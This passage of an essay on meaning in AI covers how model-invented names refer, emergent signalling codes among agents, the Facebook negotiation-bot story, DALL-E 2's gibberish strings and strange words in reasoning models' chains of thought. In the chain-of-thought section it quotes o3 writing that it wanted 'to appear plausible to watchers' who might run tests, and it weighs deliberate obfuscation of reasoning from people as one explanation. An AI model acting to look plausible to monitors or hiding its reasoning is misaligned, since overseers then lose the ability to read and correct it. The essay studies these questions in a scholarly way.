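The user who typed the request is a more promising source. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description without knowing whom the description fits. Someone can decide to call the first buyer of a book "Alfred" before anyone has bought it. Similarly, the user may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whichever person the model has chosen, or to whoever best fits the facts the model gives.

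Lederman and Mahowald answered with a case that has no user. Suppose a program feeds a model random strings, and one happens to be the request for a disguised historical figure. If the model gave the same reply, they thought, "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although nobody had intended anything. A determined bibliotechnist can deny this and class the reply with the marks made by the wind, so the example will mostly persuade people who were already inclined to agree. Ordinary automated work provides a better example. A program sets a model to work overnight, and the model creates a file, calls it "harbour" and later opens it by that name. The name refers to the file whether or not anyone ever looks at it. A person set up the system, but no one intended "harbour" to stand for that file. As with Sloman's memory locations, though, this is the easiest kind of case, because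 the file is inside the machine.

The appeal to the user also has a weakness. If the user's description is "the person you have chosen", it picks someone out only if the model has chosen someone, which is a fact about the model and may not be true. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not have settled on any object at the start. If the player has it generate its last answer again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier replies equally well. If the description is "whoever best fits these facts", the facts must single someone out. Most of the facts about Marion Starlight also fit Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day. So either the name is somewhat indefinite, or something inside the model made the text about Robespierre in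 particular.

Lederman and Mahowald thought a bibliotechnist's best option was to say that the meaning comes from the reader. They took Cappelen and Dever's principle to imply that a text is meaningful if someone could gain knowledge from it, and objected that this counts too many things as meaningful. A frog might evolve to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like the English word "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

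The frog doesn't quite refute Cappelen and Dever, who used the interpreter's knowledge to choose between theories of reference. A theory chosen this way can still require the right sort of history, and the croak has no history in English. Another part of their proposal handles Marion Starlight rather well. Following Evans, they suggested that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. The facts that GPT-4 attached to the new name came from books and articles about Robespierre, so he is their dominant source, and the name can refer to him although it is new. Saint-Just fits much of the description, but he would be the referent only if the facts had come from writing about him. This explanation doesn't depend on a user or reader. It doesn't cover the new picture, which did not exist during training, but it could be extended to information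 the model takes in while it works.

A bibliotechnist could also respond that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but the new names do not refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald expressed some sympathy for this response. Hattiangadi and Schoubye must also deny that the names refer, because they deny that any of the text has meaning. But when a model draws a house, calls its chimney "Fred" and then says that Fred is to the left of the door, anyone can check whether that is true, and it is hard to see what they would be checking if "Fred" did not refer to the chimney.

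### If the model has beliefs

The puzzle disappears if models have intentions, because then they can introduce names as people do. GPT-4 would have intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald thought that interpretationism gives some support to the idea that models have intentions. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson held versions of this view. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have a particular kind of brain.

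A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, covers many different circumstances and is easy to use. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple has that desire. But if we know that a friend wants coffee, we can easily predict that she will buy some. Physics could in principle predict this too, but no one can do the calculation. Language models seem closer to the friend. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then write that Lu reads French, teaches students and holds office hours. We can predict most of this by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. The weights explain it completely, but nobody can use them to predict it at a glance.

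People can be wrong about which explanation is good. After an hour with ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matched keywords to stock replies, a user might have been sure that it had beliefs. But the stock replies explain its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than beliefs do. A language model that constantly contradicted itself would have no beliefs either. Lederman and Mahowald argued that if we want the new names to refer, we must either accept that models have intentions or find a new theory of how names begin. They thought this gives us some reason to believe that models have intentions, but they did not claim to have proved interpretationism.

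Their argument depends on the lack of an alternative theory, and Cappelen and Dever's appeal to the source of the information looks like the start of one. If interpretationism is right, however, designers could fail to notice what their model means, because the best explanation of its behaviour might be one they hadn't thought of. But an interpretationist would have no reason to say that the model meant something no interpreter could ever work out, because a belief that nobody could state or use in a prediction would not make the model's behaviour easier to explain.

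## What happens when machines build a vocabulary among themselves?

The name "Marion Starlight" was new, but it appeared in English sentences, and the facts around it let a reader work out who it referred to. Machines can also communicate in signals that people have never used. If those signals mean anything, the meaning must come from what the machines do with them.

### A code that nobody chose

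In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how signals could acquire meanings without anyone first agreeing on them in words. He began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lanterns, "one if by land, two if by sea" (recounted in Planer and Godfrey-Smith, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, 2020). In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and signals to a receiver, who sees only the signal but is the only one who can act. Both gain if the act fits the state.

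The simplest version, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out, has two states and two signals. Suppose we split the meat robot into two machines, one with the nose and the other with the arm. Each piece of meat is either fresh or spoiling, and both are equally common. The nose can send *a* or *b*, and the arm can keep the meat or throw it away. Both machines earn a point when the arm keeps fresh meat or throws away spoiling meat. There are four possible rules for the nose and four for the arm. Of the 16 combinations, only two succeed every time:

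| | Fresh meat | Spoiling meat |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | nose sends *a*, arm keeps | nose sends *b*, arm throws away |
| Code 2 | nose sends *b*, arm keeps | nose sends *a*, arm throws away |

In Code 1, *b* goes with spoiling meat, and in Code 2 it goes with fresh meat. The codes earn the same points, so the reward can't favour either.

Lewis's players were rational agents who already had thoughts about the world. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* gives this as one reason why Lewis's model had little influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning in natural terms. Skyrms showed that much simpler learners can play the game. The nose could have one urn for each state, containing a ball marked *a* and a ball marked *b*. The arm could have one urn for each letter, containing a "keep" ball and a "throw away" ball. On each turn, each machine draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on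 it and puts it back. After a success, each machine adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn.

Suppose the first piece of meat is spoiling, the nose happens to draw *b*, and the arm happens to draw "throw away". The chance of success with the next spoiling piece rises from 1/2 to

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61.

With a fresh piece, it falls to

(1/2 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/12, or about 0.42,

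because *b* now tends to make the arm throw the meat away. But when the machines do succeed with fresh meat, they are now more likely to have used *a* than *b*, so *a* tends to become the signal for fresh meat. In 2009, Skyrms and three mathematicians proved that with two equally common states, such learners end up with one of the two perfect codes with probability 1. Early luck determines which. The programmer who wrote the rules for the urns would not know in advance what *b* was going to mean.

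*David Lewis in the lab*, by Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, found that small groups of people also quickly develop conventions of this kind. The paper also tested games in which theory predicts more difficulty, with more than two states or with some states more common than others. For example, if nine pieces of meat in ten are fresh, an arm that keeps everything is right 90 per cent of the time whatever the nose sends, so the arm may never start using the signals.

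An outsider who wants to know what *b* means can start by noting which signal the nose sends for each piece of meat. She should also send *b* herself and see whether the arm throws the meat away, because the signals might not affect what the arm does. After both tests, she still can't say whether *b* means "this is spoiling" or "throw this away", because in this game the meat to throw away is always the meat that is spoiling. That would no longer be true if the arm sometimes put spoiling meat in a freezer instead, depending on how full the freezer was.

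Her task is easy because she knows that freshness matters. If she had recorded only the weight and colour of each piece, the signals might have looked random. The designer of this game also drew up the list of states, so the only unfamiliar thing about the code is which letter goes with which state.

### Robots that formed their own categories

Luc Steels, a researcher in Brussels, let his machines form categories as well as labels. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes his experiment of that name, which ran from 1999 to 2001. Each robot was essentially a movable camera facing a board with coloured shapes on it. The agents were programs that could travel over the internet between robots in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London, Cambridge and elsewhere.

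In each game, a speaker chose a shape and looked for a category that distinguished it from the other shapes in view. If the speaker had no suitable category, it could make one by dividing the range of a measurement, such as horizontal position, in two. If it had no word for the category, it invented one from random syllables. The hearer then had to work out which shape the speaker had chosen. As Steels (1998) explained, a game succeeded if the meaning the hearer decoded fitted its own view of the scene, and otherwise both agents made repairs. For example, the hearer might link the word to a category that would have picked out the right shape.

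Agents could succeed without sharing a category. Suppose the only red shape is on the left. The speaker uses a word for "left", and the hearer takes it to mean "red" and finds the correct shape. They will keep succeeding until a red shape appears on the right. An outsider who counted successes would not notice that they meant different things by the word, just as no one could tell "wolf" from "snow" by measuring accuracy on the 100 photographs of wolves and dogs.

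So the words and some of the groupings were the agents' own. But the agents built every category from measurements Steels had given them, and a person can easily understand a category like "in the left half of the picture". People could also play against the robots and influence the vocabulary, so Steels did not claim that the machines had developed it in isolation.

### Codes that people would not have designed

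Later researchers replaced Steels's hand-built learning rules with neural networks. In the usual arrangement, as *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes it, each agent needs information that only another agent has. The agents can exchange a few symbols. They learn from rewards for the task, and nobody tells them what the messages should be. Several early papers reported that agents trained this way developed codes people could interpret.

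Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) were sceptical in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. They used 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent saw an object, and the other had to name two of its properties, such as colour and shape, and could ask two one-symbol questions. The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

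When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers as a code number for the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle. The agents got every training object right but only 25.6 per cent of the new ones, because they had no code numbers for those.

The researchers then allowed three symbols for questions and 12 for answers. A person would probably use one question symbol for each kind of property and one answer symbol for each colour, shape and style. The agents instead used the first question to convey both properties at once, and the second answer had no meaning apart from the first. The agents got 38.5 per cent of the new objects right.

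Finally, Kottur and colleagues reduced the answer symbols to four and erased the answering agent's memory after each question. X now asked for colour and Y for shape. The answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. The code had become compositional, which means that the meaning of a message depended on the meanings of its parts. Success on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent.

The restrictions did not set the meaning of any symbol, but they made the agents' code much easier for people to read. Even the code numbers referred only to colours, shapes and styles that the researchers had chosen. Anyone with enough examples could have compiled a dictionary of these numbers, though it would not have helped with an object the agents had never discussed.

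Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found something strange in the messages themselves. In human languages, common words tend to be short. The researchers gave a speaker network 1,000 inputs, some much more common than others, and trained it together with a listener network that had to identify each input from a message of up to 30 symbols. The networks succeeded, but they gave the most common inputs the longest messages. The average length, weighted by how common each input is, is

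E = Σ pᵢlᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of input *i* and lᵢ is the length of its message. These are the averages with an alphabet of 40 symbols, alongside figures for the 1,000 most common English words:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Networks with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

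The preference for long messages came from the listener. Untrained speakers didn't favour long messages, but those of trained speakers produced more distinct internal states in untrained listeners than shorter codes did, which made them easier to tell apart. Training also didn't penalise the speaker for length, whereas a person gets tired of talking. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, common inputs got shorter messages, but too large a penalty prevented the networks from learning to communicate at all.

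The reasonable assumption that short messages stand for common things would mislead someone trying to decipher such a code. But the messages stood for nothing unfamiliar. The inputs were 1,000 separate items with no properties, so the networks had no basis for grouping them and could not choose what to communicate about.

### What happened at Facebook

The best-known case of machines inventing a language comes from Facebook, and the popular version of it is wrong. *Deal or No Deal?* (Mike Lewis, not the philosopher, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) describes agents trained to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The agents first learned to imitate people from 5,808 human negotiations. Then an agent practised against a partner and earned points according to the value of the items it obtained.

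The researchers had tried letting both partners learn during practice, but found that this "led to divergence from human language". They therefore trained only one agent and paired it with a fixed model that imitated people. After every four updates based on points, they gave the learning agent one based on the human negotiations. Facebook explained these precautions in its announcement, so the team had dealt with the drift before newspapers covered it.

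The Next Web (2017) later printed some of the strange exchanges. One agent wrote that balls "have zero to me" and kept repeating "to me", while the other repeated pronouns before asking for "everything else". Dhruv Batra, who worked on this project and on Kottur's, said the agents had not been rewarded for keeping to English. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), he compared their drift from English to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, published before the story became a sensation, he compared it to the jargon of human communities. A colleague explained in the same article that the aim was to build bots that could negotiate with people.

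By the end of July, Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* was repeating a report that the company had shut the system down because "things got out of hand". International Business Times UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who warned that we did not know what the bots were saying and that this could be lethal in military machines. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how the story spread and pointed out that the researchers had reprogrammed the agents, not shut the project down in alarm. Batra publicly called the sensational coverage irresponsible, according to Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017).

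The calmer accounts also went too far when they said that the two agents understood each other perfectly. Batra's example of the five copies was an illustration, not a translation of the agents' messages. The paper mentions the drift only briefly and doesn't analyse the new code. To find out whether the number of repetitions meant anything, someone would have had to change it and see whether the partner made a different deal. Some of the repetition may have been a meaningless by-product of training.

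Negotiation also differs from David Lewis's game because the two sides want different outcomes. Even when they used fluent English, Mike Lewis and colleagues' agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could give it up later. An outsider who inferred the meaning of "I want the balls" from what each agent valued would get it wrong whenever an agent was bluffing.

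### Language models that settle on a letter

Andrea Baronchelli and others simplified robot experiments like those of Steels into the naming game, a model of how a whole population comes to use one word. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) describes a version in which agents meet in random pairs. The speaker picks a word it knows for an object, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer also knows the word, both forget their other words for the object. If not, the hearer learns it. No agent tries to create a common vocabulary, but the population eventually agrees on one word.

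*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a similar game played by populations of language models. In the main experiment, 24 copies of a model met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters, but the prompt didn't tell it that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement.

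The populations preferred some letters even when single copies showed almost no preference at first. When Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, had only Q and M to choose from, it started with M 50.8 per cent of the time. By its third encounter, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. After failing with M and then Q, a copy went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Differences like this pushed populations towards M, which a designer who tested only the model's first choice would not have predicted.

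Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The number needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies such models on networks instead of in random pairings, for up to 100,000 rounds, again with two competing words.

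Nobody designed these conventions, but it is hard to see what the winning letter means. The example prompt calls the letters "actions" and doesn't mention anything for them to name, whereas Baronchelli's original game at least had an object to name. If every agent says M every time, a newcomer learns nothing about the world from M. It is a convention like driving on the left, whereas the nose in the meat game sends different letters for different pieces of meat.

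In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents running on the language model gpt-5.4-mini played David Lewis's game with objects described by familiar features. The sender had to indicate one object among several, using a restricted signal that had no prior meaning. The study found that the language the agents could invent depended on how each one stored what it had learned in earlier rounds. The model had learned about the features of objects from human text, and the new signals mapped onto this "already structured meaning space", so a person who speaks English already has most of the concepts she needs to read such a code.

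Researchers have since made the tasks more demanding. The agents in *GlossoGen* (2026) are language models that need information from one another to complete complex tasks. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) examines when a new word can become a stable, shared way for artificial agents to pick out things they perceive, and how far this depends on whether those things form a coherent group to the senses. This comes closer to groupings that people might not share, though the study covers learning and sharing a word rather than unconstrained invention.

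### How much did the designers decide?

In all these experiments, people chose the task and what counted as success, which would disqualify the experiments under Taddeo and Floridi's ban on imported meaning. But as with the single meat robot, choosing the reward doesn't determine what a signal means, since both codes in the meat game earn the same points.

The designers had much more control over what the signals could be about. Kottur's agents received each object as a colour, a shape and a style, so their symbols could hardly stand for anything else. Even Steels's robots could divide up only the measurements he had given them. These are the mildest cases of not understanding a machine, because the designers already had the concepts and just didn't know which signals expressed them.

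No agent in these experiments is known to have referred to a kind of thing that people had never thought of, but researchers may not have looked very widely. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* points out that hardly anyone has studied whether agents develop ways to refer to themselves, because most research has concentrated on how they refer to the world around them. A signal that worked like "I" would refer to something the designers had not listed but would not find hard to understand.

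Designers have less control when the agents look at photographs. In a game from 2017, a sender saw two photographs and used symbols to tell a receiver which one was the target. In *How Agents See Things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni found evidence against the natural assumption that the symbols stood for the kinds of objects in the pictures. The sender's and receiver's internal states matched each other closely but did not capture those kinds. After training on photographs, the agents could even communicate about images of random noise, which contain no objects.

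These agents also grouped things in an unfamiliar way. They seem to have used low-level visual differences that were enough to tell two images apart, and nobody had told them to ignore the objects. A designer who matched the symbols with the objects in the photographs might have compiled a plausible dictionary and discovered it was wrong only when she showed the agents the noise.

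## Have trained models used words in senses nobody intended?

Unlike the agents that sent messages about photographs, which started with meaningless symbols, language models start with words that people already use, and mostly use them as people do. But further training can change how often a model writes a word and in what contexts, and the result sometimes looks like a private vocabulary. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a word has a new sense or no longer means anything.

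### What would show a new sense

Suppose a cook writes "blue" beside some pieces of meat in her notes, although none of the meat is blue. We could conclude that the word had a new sense if three things were true. First, across different recipes and days, the word appears beside meat that has started to spoil and nowhere else. Second, the word affects what the kitchen hand does when he reads the notes. He throws the meat away if the word is there and keeps it if someone has erased it. Third, he also throws the meat away if someone replaces "blue" with "starting to spoil".

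The paraphrase matters because a word can have an effect without meaning anything. A cook who mutters "right then" before every cut may cut badly if told to be quiet, but a cough might steady her just as well. So it helps to try a meaningless replacement too. If any noise has the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the word's meaning.

The test can miss some senses, because a paraphrase can only confirm a sense that somebody can put into words. If a word's use is regular and makes a difference but no paraphrase can replace it, the word may express a concept that people lack, or it may work in some way that has nothing to do with meaning. Text doesn't pass any part of the test just by being hard to read. Doctors' notes often are, yet every word in them may have its usual meaning.

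### The farmers and the birds

The first well-known candidate came from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for turning captions into pictures. When a caption called for writing in the picture, the system usually drew gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, claimed that this gibberish was not random. They asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and then used the subtitles as new captions. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested that the farmers were perhaps talking about birds that interfered with their vegetables.

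A longer string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", produced bugs or pests in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. When Daras and Dimakis joined the two strings with the word "eating", some pictures showed birds eating bugs. They reported that the method often failed and that reliable strings were hard to find. In some artistic styles, even the bird string produced flying insects.

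Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or that nobody had found one yet. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, he got things to do with the sea when he added "3D render" to the string for bugs, and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". But he conceded that the bird string gave him birds every time. Daras answered that the strings worked in easy captions but not in hard ones, and that this was an adversarial attack. Such an attack uses an input chosen to make a system misbehave, and it doesn't have to work every time. That is a reasonable point about security, but in making it Daras gives up most of the claim about vocabulary, because a string that produces bugs only when nothing else is in the caption is a poor candidate for a word that means "bugs".

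English words also caused problems in longer captions. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* that the system sometimes drew both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same picture, and that one word could change how two separate things looked. So we can't expect gibberish words to work more reliably than English ones. Still, an English caption asking for cartoon bugs probably wouldn't produce grandmothers.

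The bird string does best on the test. It worked in several captions, including one for a cartoon, and "birds" is a good paraphrase. But this shows only what DALL-E 2 did when given the string. If the string belonged to the system's own vocabulary, it should also appear when the system draws text about birds. Joscha Bach objected that DALL-E 2 drew different "secret words" each time. In his view they were random strings, and a random string can happen to fall in a consistent region of the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers the system used to represent text. Daras and Dimakis had similarly conjectured that the string's embedding lay close to that of "bird".

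There may be an ordinary reason why "Apoploe" produced birds. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* pointed out that the word resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds. DALL-E 2 broke words into pieces before processing them, so a piece of the Latin name could have led it to draw birds. The article also noted that the system had to draw something even when it didn't recognise a caption. The article did not present either explanation as complete, and outsiders could not inspect the system to check.

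Selection theories of content make the claim look even weaker. Presumably the string never appeared in training, so training can't have kept it because it correlated with birds. It is like an output D that happens to respond to spoiling fat but has never influenced the robot. If the Latin name explains the effect, people had already given that name its meaning. Whichever explanation is right, the sense that Daras and Dimakis recovered was "birds", a concept people already had.

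### Strange words in o3's reasoning

A more serious candidate appeared in the chain of thought of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A chain of thought is the text such a model writes before its answer. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, discusses several examples. In one, o3 wrote that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers", who might run tests. In another, it wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In a third, it repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, and went back to the question.

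Some of these examples are stranger than others. "Watchers" is easy to paraphrase as "whoever may be checking this", which is close to the word's ordinary meaning, so o3 had at most narrowed that meaning. One commenter on the post heard religious language in it, and another thought it was just what anyone would call people who might read one's notes. "Vantage" is much harder to paraphrase, because o3 used it as a verb and also in strings with no grammar. English speakers talk about letting an idea marinate, so when o3 wrote "Let's marinade" in the middle of a chemistry problem, it may have meant "let me think about this". Replacing the phrase with those words would be a fair test of this guess.

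How could training produce such habits? Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and the program scores only the final answers. In a common version called GRPO, attempt *i* receives the number

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

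Suppose that two attempts out of eight succeed. Each success receives about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If "marinade" appears once in each of the successful attempts and once in a failed one, its total is

2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88,

even if it contributed nothing. Over many problems, pure coincidences tend to cancel out. But a word that usually comes just after good reasoning will go on sharing the credit for it. A word can also deserve its credit, if using it in a slightly new way helps the model keep track of something. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the score doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the text.

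### Six explanations

1a3orn distinguished six possible causes of strange text, which could act together. The second is named after the spandrel, which in evolutionary biology is a feature that arose as a by-product and not because it was useful.

| Explanation | Why the words appear | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| New and better language | They help the model think more efficiently | Removing them does a lot of harm, and their frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
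| Spandrels | Training credits words that merely accompany good reasoning | Removing them does little or no harm |
| Context refresh | Filler gets the model out of a repetitive line of thought | They come in large chunks, removing them does some harm, and models with tools write fewer of them |
| Deliberate obfuscation | They hide the reasoning from people | They are more common where someone is likely to check |
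| Natural drift | Usage wanders without any benefit | A penalty for non-human language costs nothing |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned habits interfere with each other | They appear on unusual questions and do not increase greatly during training |

Only some of these explanations would give a word a new sense. A better language would have to consist of meaningful words. Drift can change what words mean without making them more useful, as it does in human languages. Obfuscation would turn words into a kind of cipher. But a word that is a spandrel, filler or the result of a clash of habits needn't mean anything.

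The evidence against obfuscation is fairly good. 1a3orn reported that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text. The figure was 6,943 for puzzles about the model's own conduct, where it had more reason to expect someone to read its reasoning. The model therefore used the word slightly less where it would have had a reason to hide something.

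The prediction about frequencies is less useful. The Zipf–Mandelbrot law describes how, in human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. But in 1957 the psychologist George Miller showed that random typing on a keyboard with a space bar produces "words" with roughly the same distribution. So a vocabulary that fits the law might still be meaningless, although a poor fit would probably mean it isn't a language.

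DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided some evidence about drift when it trained its reasoning model R1, which tended to mix languages. In a passage that Arun Jose quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that rewarding the model for the proportion of words in the target language made it perform slightly worse. 1a3orn thought that drift was probably not the whole explanation for the mixing, because if it were, the reward should not have hurt performance. But a small loss might be expected even then, since the extra reward was for something other than right answers. The result also doesn't point to new meanings, since a Chinese word for "at least" still means "at least" in an English sentence.

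Removing the words would not separate all the explanations, because removal should do harm whether the words form a better language or refresh the context. Testing paraphrases would distinguish these two. If "vantage" helps because of what it means, a phrase with the same meaning should help too, but if it only fills space, other filler should also help. Even then, more than one explanation could apply over a word's history. 1a3orn suggested that a word might begin as a spandrel, survive because it happened to refresh the context, and only later acquire a role in the reasoning.

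### Jose's measurements and what became of them

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose tried to measure how common unreadable reasoning was. For R1, he took 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, removed the multiple-choice options, and had the model attempt each one three times. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the reasoning for illegibility, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1 averaged 4.30, and 29.4 per cent of its texts scored above 7. Some ran unrelated words and fragments together, as in "Thereforexxx after lengthy reasoning".

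The blogger nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and rarely seen anything like this. Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, many companies run copies of it, and nostalgebraist suspected that the company Jose had used, Targon, was running it incorrectly. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's own code but with a different company, Novita:

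| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the Novita texts scored above 5. The difference in accuracy was largest where Targon's copy was least readable. On questions for which its texts averaged 7 or more, Targon's copy was wrong 78 per cent of the time and Novita's copy 48 per cent.

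Jose agreed that faulty set-ups had contaminated his results and that the paper did not support some of its claims. He added that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. He still thought that unreadable text might help a model reach an answer, even if readable text would help it more. Across 100 generated attempts at each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall relation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

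After the rerun, R1 is no longer a good example of a model that reasons in words of its own. The strange text from Targon's copy came from a fault in running the model, so it can't be a vocabulary that R1 learned in training. The result doesn't affect the evidence from o3. OpenAI runs that model itself, and the same few strange words recur in its output, whereas the fragments in R1's texts looked almost random.

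Even before the rerun, Jose said in a comment on 1a3orn's post that his results supported a version of the spandrel explanation. He had not claimed that models were inventing a language. He thought the meaning of the odd tokens played no part in the reasoning, but that the tokens might still be slightly useful, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. He expected removing them to hurt performance a little. He also recognized that the experiment would be hard to interpret, because a model that loses the words it normally writes is working from unfamiliar text, and this alone could make it perform worse.

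Another comment on the post quoted researchers at Meta who had seen gibberish while training a model to write programs. The gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer at first. Later it could increase, because some attempts that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them. We would expect this under the spandrel explanation, but it would also fit gibberish that had become useful.

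### Where "Wait" came from

For most odd words, nobody outside the company that developed the model can trace how it came to use them, because the company has not released the model's earlier versions. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces one word, "Wait", through models whose earlier versions were released. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. DeepSeek reported that such words became more common during training, which encouraged the idea that reinforcement learning had taught models to use them.

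Kou and colleagues looked at 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, and it wrote "wait" four times in more than two million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that started without the word began using it when developers trained them on written-out reasoning.

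OLMo-3 had the fullest history, with public versions from every stage of training. At the end of the first stage, it hardly used "wait". The rate jumped to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in a middle stage, when the training data included reasoning texts. Reinforcement learning then raised it from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0. But the increase depended on the training recipe. Kou and colleagues taught another model to use "wait" with 512 examples, then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The word vanished while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, so the model could do without it.

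They also tested what "wait" signalled by giving OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error added, and recording whether the model wrote the word in its next two sentences.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

To measure how well the word separated the two cases, they used a standard formula from the study of perception,

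d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Before reinforcement learning, d′ was −0.07 − (−0.85), or about 0.77 before rounding. Afterwards it was 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29. "Wait" had become a better sign of an error, although the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong.

The use of "wait" changed, and Kou and colleagues could say by how much, but its sense seems to have stayed the same. A cook who becomes quicker to say "wait" when a sauce looks odd hasn't given the word a new meaning. In OLMo-3 the word even lost its comma over time, much as common expressions get shortened in human speech, but it didn't come to stand for anything else. "Wait" probably also fails the second part of the test, since earlier work that Kou and colleagues cite found that suppressing such words does little harm to models'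 performance.

The study's evidence is limited because it compared models that differed in more than one respect, covered only models of modest size, and used reinforcement learning on mathematics in English. It also counted uses of a word, and a model can reconsider a step without writing that word. A word like "vantage" in o3 might have a different history. But the study shows that a sudden rise in a word's use during reinforcement learning does not prove that the word, or its sense, began there.

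### Is drift the default?

In 2026, 1a3orn and nostalgebraist debated with Bronson Schoen whether words routinely change meaning when training rewards only final answers. Schoen had worked on an earlier study of o3's reasoning.

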